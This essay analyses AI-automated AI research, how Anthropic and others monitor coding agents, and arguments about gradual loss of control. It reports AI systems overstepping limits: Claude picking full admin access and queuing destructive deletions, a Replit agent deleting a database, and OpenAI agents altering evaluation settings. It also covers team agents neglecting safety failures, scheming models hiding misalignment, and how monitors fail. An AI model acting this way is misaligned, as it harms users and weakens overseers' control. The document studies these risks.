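Models improve because a company trains them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use that power better. If each accounted for half of past progress, doubling the overall pace while computing power grows as before would require better methods to contribute three times as much as they used to, or 1.5 times the old overall pace instead of 0.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

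Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally:

$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing power}}$$

If experiment computing power doesn't change, doubling progress takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close. The match gives her estimate only limited support, because the staff figure is the kind of self-report that Anthropic discounted in March.

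The weak point is the assumption about experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since otherwise their ideas would queue up untested. He uses a similar model, taken from Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment computing power}^{0.45}$$

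If AI triples the labour and nothing else changes, progress is 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its computing power for experiments, progress is 3 times as fast, and the extra computing power accounts for more than half of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that, with this included, AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration. His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding on training, because the computing power used to train a finished model is separate from that used to test ideas for it.

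It would also change Cotra's estimate. In her model, researchers who get three times the computing power need only three times the labour, not nine, to triple progress in methods. That is close to what staff estimated in the March poll.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more processors only because Claude had made each researcher faster, one person could fairly credit the result to Claude and another to the processors. The difference matters more for control, because a company or a government can count and limit processors, while it's much harder to measure how much thinking an agent has done for an engineer. Tadepalli therefore sees his result as favouring rules that restrict the computing power used for research.

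### A threshold that Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

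In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

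Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined about 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra interprets the later assessment to mean that Anthropic has now crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

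In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, first published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR did not say that the risk was high, and the conclusion could still be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check when a company keeps the best evidence private.

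A threshold of 2 is also difficult to apply when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the company waits for better data whenever an estimate is near the threshold, it may cross the threshold long before it admits to it. An early warning should probably take effect when crossing is plausible rather than proven. Anthropic wrote its own threshold and, unlike a medical device manufacturer, can revise it without a regulator's permission. It also measures its own progress towards the threshold, although it invited METR to look.

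### The five questions, and a wait of 14 days

The answers for Anthropic's agents depend on how much of the work people hand over at once. People handed over more at once in the weak-supervision project than they do in ordinary engineering.

| Question | Everyday work that Claude "leads" | The weak-supervision project |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | An employee, often in a sentence or two | Researchers chose the problem and the scoring rubric |
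| What starts an action? | The request, then the agent's own plan, which can include handing work to other agents | The researchers' instructions, then each result |
| Who approves it? | A person approves the output | People set the direction; the agents designed every experiment |
| Can the system change its own goal, tests or powers? | It writes code that helps build its successor; people choose the goals | It could change its methods; people had written the scoring rubric |
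| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Engineers can remove bad code if they notice it | Researchers could reject the method, but not recover the computing power |

Epoch AI's levels don't capture the fourth question. Claude could lead a task as harmless as redrawing a chart or as important as writing the tests that the next Claude must pass, and both would count as level 4. An index that listed the important tasks separately would give much better warning than the overall 26% does.

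The fifth question is harder to answer for model development than for a database, because a fault in one model can affect the next. Suppose Claude writes slightly flawed training code and an engineer finds the flaw three months later. She can correct the code in an afternoon, but a model that Anthropic trained with it may already be helping to develop the next model, and she would have to work out which of its contributions to trust.

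On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making models more capable. The delay gives staff time to look for faults before the model's code and ideas enter the next one. Two weeks should be enough to find problems that appear in testing, but not those that take months of use to notice.

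The more useful a new model is, the more research time the company loses by waiting to use it. A 14-day wait sets the company back by a little over two days if the model would make research 1.2 times as fast as the old one does, and by a week if it would make research twice as fast. The wait is therefore most tempting to shorten for the models that people have most reason to check.

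## When AI reviews and approves the work of AI

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives people time to check a new model, but ordinary agent work gets far less attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user request sets off an average of about ten actions, and sometimes over 100. Claude reads files, edits code, runs commands and writes an average of 2,400 words before the user's next turn, which take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical session has about four turns, so reading everything takes 40 minutes, or two hours for a user running three agents at once.

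Few people will review and approve an AI's work all day, and a company that insisted on it would lose most of the speed it was paying for. So companies have started to let software, including other AI models, give some of these approvals instead.

### What replaces a person's approval

The simplest replacement is a permission set in advance. A user can let an agent run a project's tests without asking, or keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users in a hurry tend to set permissions too loosely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 48% of the tool's command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that allowed practically any command.

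An AI code reviewer reads a proposed change and points out bugs before the change joins the shared code. Anthropic found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real gain. But the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them, and a test on known failures doesn't show how many harmless changes it would have held up.

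A monitor can also check an action just before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, under the name "auto mode". A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

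Anthropic describes some of Claude's actions that were blocked within the company. In one case, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The first case is a small example of a system extending its own powers, though nothing suggests that Claude wanted the extra access for any purpose.

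In the last layer, another model reviews the records of finished work, flags anything suspicious and sends the worst cases to people. This review comes too late to prevent an action, but the model can consider how the whole session turned out.

### A billion decisions in a month

Anthropic's September release, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported how much research Claude leads, also covers how well the company oversees its agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and that the monitor that checks actions beforehand blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. The later review flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

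A person sees about one in every 2,000 flagged records. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time employees.

Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the software ranks the records. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 contain a serious problem. People would see all 40 if the ranking were perfect, but only about one a year if it were no better than chance. Anthropic could check the ranking by having staff read a random sample of low-priority records, as the email company could with its spam folder. The sample would have to be large, though. If staff read 1,000 records and found nothing serious, they could be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 were serious, which still allows for nearly 300 a week.

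The blocking rate is even harder to interpret. It would be the same one in 47,000 if the monitor had stopped 84% of 25,000 attempted dangerous actions, if it had stopped 1% of 2.1 million, or if all 21,000 blocks had been false alarms. Likewise, a falling rate could mean that the agents behaved better or that the monitor got worse at catching dangerous actions.

A monitor that isn't running has a block rate of zero. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this kind of failure in a different set of safeguards. Anyone who looked only at the number of blocks on that channel would have seen no sign of a problem.

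Outsiders also can't compare companies by their blocking rates. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says its AI reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But Cursor's preset rules and sandbox deal with most actions first, so the reviewer checks mainly the doubtful ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. A session contains many actions, so this figure isn't comparable with either of the others.

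To interpret a monitor's blocking rate, readers also need to know at least what share of known dangerous actions the monitor catches and what share of its blocks are mistakes.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic has measured the first of these for both auto mode and people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer.

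Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both, and that requiring a person's approval on top of auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

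This is the best recent experiment on automation bias among people who supervise coding agents, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had commercial reasons to make the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a year of her work. But habits in real use are not much more encouraging, since users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are surely harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time.

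That difference may arise partly because people have opinions about plans and rarely about shell commands. Still, it suggests that people engage more when they can answer the question. The user should decide whether to rebuild the payment page before the sale, but software should check whether one of 60 nearly identical commands has the wrong folder in it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the job, and a model graded the harm.

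The classifier is still not reliable. The programmer Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Monitoring may also get harder. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. In pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor and colleagues found that many properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many of the techniques are new and that researchers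 understand their limits poorly. A catch rate of 89% therefore describes one classifier in mid-2026 and has to be measured again for each new model.

### What experienced users hand over

People had begun to give up step-by-step approval before it stopped being the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

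The same people interrupted Claude more often. Users with about ten sessions behind them stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that being able to intervene matters more than approving every action. It therefore advises governments not to require such approval, which it says would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

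The experiment with the 1,053 testers supports the second half of this argument. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also does not generally require people to approve each decision.

The first half is less secure, because an interruption isn't necessarily supervision. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they found it slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. So the rate largely measures how often people steer the agent towards the result they want. This is useful to know, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice a harmful action. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more steering.

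In some arrangements, nobody is in a position to intervene while agents work. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Until then, the classifier is the only check on the agents' actions. The engineers can still reject the code, but they would learn of any irreversible action too late to prevent it.

In the June study of Claude Code, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In sessions where Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it performed about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution.

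Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The percentages count all decisions equally, whatever their consequences. The Replit agent's deletion of Lemkin's database during a code freeze, for example, was an execution decision. Someone who makes every planning decision but no execution decisions may not know what the agent did to reach the goal they chose.

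The study also found that users' knowledge still matters. Claude rated how well each user understood the task. On similar work, sessions with novices met a strict test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with nothing written, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else. An agent's supervisor evidently needs to understand the work, which is a problem if supervising an agent makes people understand it less.

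### Losing the skill to review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mainly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine handles by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and a human has to take over.

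Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways this could happen with agents. One is fatigue within a working day, as with the testers who approved more and more dangerous commands. The other is a loss of skill over months or years. A programmer who no longer writes code gets less practice at spotting its errors, and one who learned the job with an agent may never have had the skill. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

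The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. One finding cited for lost skill, and described as initial evidence, is that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between parts of the brain. This is far from showing that an engineer's reviews get worse after two years with an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examined how developers supervise coding agents, notes that most research on oversight has concerned conventional AI. Long-term studies of people who supervise agents would help most, but agents have not been in wide use long enough for there to be many.

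One objection is that people may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also doubt that habits can keep up with systems that change so fast. The second reply seems stronger, because a user who has spent six months learning where one model makes mistakes has to start again when a new model replaces it.

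They also describe a feedback loop like the one in the spam filter that learned from missing clicks. Companies often train models on users' reactions, and may count an approval as a sign of success. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a long one that admits doubts. A model trained on her approvals would learn to write more summaries of the confident kind, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed system.

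### Why adding an AI reviewer may not help

Software doesn't get tired after 50 requests, which is a good reason to prefer it for routine checks. But AI agents that share a job can neglect it, much as people on a committee can.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both in this test, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, and even if the program treats nobody else, the average cost is $1,445.

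The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. An agent working alone leaned towards catching the disease. A team of nine copies of the same model, with one managing and eight each writing part of the program, caught far fewer cases. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent with Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7.

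Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. In the arrangement that worked most reliably, the manager first wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent was then responsible for meeting them and could change any file.

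Srinivasan and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for safety failures. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so this behaviour isn't simply a fault. But a program that sends sick patients home can be made up of eight parts that are each sound, so a reviewer who looks at them one at a time can approve them all.

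The size of the effect varies widely. Two less capable models lost only one and five points on this task, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap here, had the smallest on another task. The researchers also made the goals impossible to reconcile, and goals in ordinary projects seldom conflict so completely. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure safety by the number of reviewers. The layers of approval could fail together in a similar way if an engineer skims a change because the monitor has checked it, and the monitor's designers accept some misses because an engineer will read the change.

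### Where a person's approval is worth most

Anthropic and its critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want clear limits within which agents need no approval, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and related changes grouped so that a person can review them together. They object to treating a person's presence as proof of oversight, and Anthropic's own data support that objection.

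The question, then, is which decisions people should still make. In February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to a coding session with 40 actions, a person asked to approve only the irreversible ones would get about one request every three sessions, instead of 40 per session, and might well read it. But the estimate relies on Claude's assessment of individual actions, and software would have to recognise irreversible actions before it could request approval for them.

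The answers to the five questions for a coding agent change as follows.

| Question | A person approves each action | Software approves and people check a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | The user, through requests and permissions | The same, with the developer's rules for the classifier |
| What starts an action? | The user's request, then the agent's plan | The same |
| Who approves it? | The user, who says yes 97% of the time | The classifier, or the user after repeated blocks |
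| Can the system change its goal, tests or powers? | It can ask for more access, and a tired user may grant it | It can try to take more access, and the classifier may stop it |
| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Before the action, if the user reads the request | Usually only afterwards, if someone notices |

### Testing the reviewers

A company that relies on human reviewers can measure how well they review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. These signs are only indirect, since a falling rate of disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved.

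Planted errors, which they call canaries, directly measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes. The company inserts a known mistake into the agent's work, checks whether the reviewer catches it, and removes it before it does any harm. Unlike the blocking rate, this catch rate has a known denominator, the number of errors planted. A reliable estimate requires a fair number of them. A reviewer who catches four out of 20 has a measured rate of 20%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure sooner and avoids scoring individual employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data to judge performance, and that people who know how they are measured will adjust their work to score well. A reviewer might learn to recognise only the planted mistakes.

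One recommendation for preserving skill is that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate out of reviewing before their attention fails. Both practices take working hours, so they are easy to cut when a deadline approaches. A company could limit the time spent by basing them on reviewers' results, for example by giving a reviewer a break or retraining after they miss canaries.

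The same test works on the monitoring software. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems, and they could plant errors to see whether the monitor catches them, as well as whether the staff do. They could also check who changes the monitor's rules. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it may write some of the code that checks its own work. A person should read Claude's changes to that code in full, even if each one takes ten minutes.

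## Whether step-by-step delegation leads to loss of control

Most changes to the code that checks an AI's work are harmless, and reading each one takes ten minutes, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to stop reading them. According to the accumulation argument, many choices like this, each sensible at the time, can together lead to a loss of control. The argument has five steps:

1. Handing a decision to software saves time or money.
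2. Organisations that refuse fall behind competitors that accept.
3. People who decide less lose the skill and time to oversee what they have handed over.
4. The decisions they hand over come to include the tests and limits that the software works under.
5. Taking the decisions back becomes too expensive.

People could then keep the legal right to stop a system long after losing the practical ability to do so.

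### From saved time to lost control

The easiest step in the argument to establish is that delegation saves work. SnelStart's staff could not have checked 28,000 databases by hand, and Google's operators could not have adjusted a cooling plant 288 times a day.

Competitive pressure varies more. Suppose two AI developers are level, and one reviews its agents' work so carefully that it moves 20% more slowly. After a year it is about ten weeks behind. Whether it has to give up the reviews depends partly on the rules its rival faces, and AI developers mostly set such rules for themselves. A maker of heart monitors, by contrast, gains little by skipping the tests in its FDA plan, because it could face legal action and its rivals have to follow their plans too.

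A company could lose oversight too gradually for anyone to notice. Suppose its staff would catch 90% of serious faults, and each handover makes them miss 3% of the faults they would otherwise have caught. One handover lowers the rate to 87.3%, a drop small enough to overlook, but 20 handovers lower it to 49%. As with the slowly worsening spam filter, only a fixed minimum would trigger an alarm, and even that would fail if the company had also let software adjust that minimum.

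That is why control of the tests matters. The email company's manager deliberately gave up control to stop the alerts, but software can also take it. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers.

Delegation becomes harder to reverse for ordinary reasons. If the email company wanted engineers to approve every filter again after five years of automatic releases, it would have to hire them, teach them to recognize a bad filter, and slow down every other system that relied on a new filter arriving at four in the morning.

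None of this requires a misaligned AI with goals of its own, though such an AI would make most of the steps worse.

| Step | With software that does as it is told | What a misaligned AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Software is faster and cheaper | It could behave well for a while to gain more powers |
| Competition | Customers and investors reward speed | Little; the pressure comes from people |
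| Lost oversight | People get less practice and check less | It could hide faults from those who still look |
| Control of the tests | A manager lets software adjust a limit | It could change the limit without permission |
| Costly reversal | Staff have left and other systems depend on it | It could obstruct a rollback |

### The dispute over tool AI

Long before today's AI agents existed, people were arguing about whether advisory software would stay advisory. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

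Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The tool then reports that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. He thought even a very intelligent AI could work this way and would have no reason to deceive its users.

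Karnofsky also described how a tool might gain autonomy. Its programmers could let it skip human review of particular steps, such as data collection, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. He meant this as a cautious procedure, but the accumulation argument begins with the same procedure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that human approval means little if the human can't understand what the software proposes. A chess program may base a move on billions of possible continuations. A biologist may have no way to confirm that a proposed DNA sequence will produce the protein the software predicts. Asking for plans that people can understand may lead the software to favour explanations that people find convincing over ones that are true.

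Yudkowsky also argued that software doesn't naturally stop at giving advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking a person, because asking would take more effort than the answer was worth. Google's cooling software supports him on this point, since it went from advising operators to controlling plants directly in about two years.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that economic pressure will turn AI tools in general into agents. As software gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose software needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If the next model does the job in one hour, dropping the same check saves 50%. Measured by the share of time saved, the company now has five times as strong a reason to drop the check, even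 though a fault would do as much harm as before.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess is one of the easiest places for people to become unnecessary because it has a fixed goal and an undisputed result, whereas a hiring manager's judgement is harder to test.

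Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The cooling controller does a little of this when it tries a setting to learn from the result. An agent can also always decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool. This argument is sound about performance, but it leaves out the harm from mistakes an agent makes while learning when not to act.

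Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. The pressure does not always favour less oversight. For example, Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula over a neural network partly because engineers could read it.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption, which underlies much of this dispute, that very capable AI would be one powerful agent. He expected many services, each built for a limited task. A translation service, for instance, might need deep knowledge of history and psychology to translate well, but if developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would have no reason to spend computing power on anything else.

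AI research could work the same way. One service might propose designs, another might test them, and others might collect data or compare results. Together they could produce better services, including research services, so AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself or directing the whole process. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later newsletter article, makes the same case, describing specialised tools that automate routine tasks and researchers who combine those tools into larger workflows.

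Drexler separated three roles that people can play in such research. Participants do part of the work and may delay it, guides set objectives and judge results, and monitors watch for danger and can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so a company could automate the loop completely without giving up either.

Drexler also thought that competition would push people to hand over only certain decisions, such as those in missile defence, where a system has to react faster than a person can. A strategy takes months or years to carry out, so people have time to think about which one to choose, and software good enough to choose a strategy could instead offer them several good ones. Drexler expected senior people to keep the choice because they would gain little by giving it up.

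AlphaEvolve fits this picture well, since people write its scoring code and decide whether to use what it finds. Anthropic's agents fit less well, because the same general-purpose model writes training code, designs experiments and reviews other agents' work. Drexler relied on keeping basic research separate from systems that act in the world, which is difficult when one model does both.

Monitoring from outside the loop also has a drawback. It avoids delay, but people can't stop each action beforehand, and a great deal can happen before they intervene. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise, and argues that automation will probably speed up work on capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than work on alignment. At Anthropic, people already read only a tiny share of the records that software flags.

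A choice between options can also give people less control than it seems to, because whoever writes the options decides what to leave out. Drexler proposed that developers train advisers to describe what would happen if a client took their advice, without rewarding them for getting the client to take it. He acknowledged that competition might still favour advice that people like over advice that helps them.

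His model is therefore a good answer to the claim that automated research must produce a single AI with plans of its own, but a weaker one to the accumulation argument, which applies equally to many services that each do what they are told.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the accumulation argument to whole societies. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas. A government that let its population starve would soon have no workers or soldiers.

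If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, the need for people to do it would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, and so has less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. If software also ran its police and army, no officer could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

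People also cannot count on one institution to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with payments funded by AI profits. This would solve the immediate income problem, but citizens would then depend on the state they once funded. The companies that gain most from automation can also spend their profits lobbying for more of it.

Skills can disappear before the software that replaces them is ready. A student who expects AI to do most accounting in ten years has less reason to train as an accountant, and firms have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants makes automation more attractive.

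The milder outcome in the paper is a rich society in which people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen while every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this gradual loss of control.

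The account explains well why small decisions might all push in the same direction, but it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is. The account depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role, which is a much stronger condition than AI being useful in most of them. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since a state can have plenty of money and still need people to run it.

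### A threat map for automated AI research

Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, describes a different danger in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026). The paper traces ways an AI system could cause a loss of control through its own actions, without people taking part.

The map applies when a developer uses an AI system for AI research and the system is highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning it pursues its own goals covertly. The main worry is that such a system could pass its misalignment on to the models it helps build. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the system does everything perfectly or always escapes detection, but it thinks a developer could use a scheming system without knowing it, because the system would try to hide its scheming.

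A developer that could reliably build AI with no hidden goals would block every path that Apollo Research maps, but would do little to stop the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Stronger voting rights or a tax on AI profits might slow that drift without preventing a scheming model from corrupting its successor. The two dangers are connected because a company that cuts back on review to save time also makes it easier for a misaligned system to go unnoticed.

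### Why experts disagree about automated research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go:

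- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research, but each improvement is harder to find and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation, so they limit the overall pace and people remain closely involved.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very fast.

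Those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could both explain away evidence against their views. When AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a basic limit on their intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software that someone would soon fix. Likewise, if AI takes over more research tasks each year, an optimist sees a trend, and a sceptic replies that companies are automating the easy tasks first.

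Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data on automation will settle the matter in advance. For example, METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show how much further the speedup will go. If 40% of the work can't be automated and takes as long as ever, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times, and the company may be close to that limit. If everything can be automated, the same doubling is an early stage of a much larger speedup.

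The most informative evidence may arrive last. The report ranks research tasks by difficulty, from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a research strategy. It found no benchmarks for the two hardest groups, and warns that signs of progress on them may not appear until shortly before full automation.

Even participants who expected full automation disagreed about its effects outside AI companies. A system that is excellent at AI research might quickly learn medicine or manufacturing. Or it might need large amounts of new data and slow physical experiments in each field, which would give governments some time to respond. Despite these disagreements, participants broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

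### Bottlenecks in experiments and judgement

Critics of the more extreme scenarios point to work that AI can't speed up. Experiments need processors and time, and someone has to decide which results to believe. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development would not be enough to produce AI that surpasses people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that uses a set of scores to improve its successors may produce models that score higher without being more capable overall.

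Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reaches the opposite conclusion about research itself. He wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that he now expected AI to automate AI research from end to end, a view he called reluctant. He has a commercial interest in AI but also sees more of this work than most critics do.

The accumulation argument can still hold without full automation. A bottleneck keeps people in the process but doesn't guarantee that they control it. If human review is the slowest step, managers have the most reason to shorten it. People are safer when the bottleneck is something a company can't skip, such as a shortage of processors.

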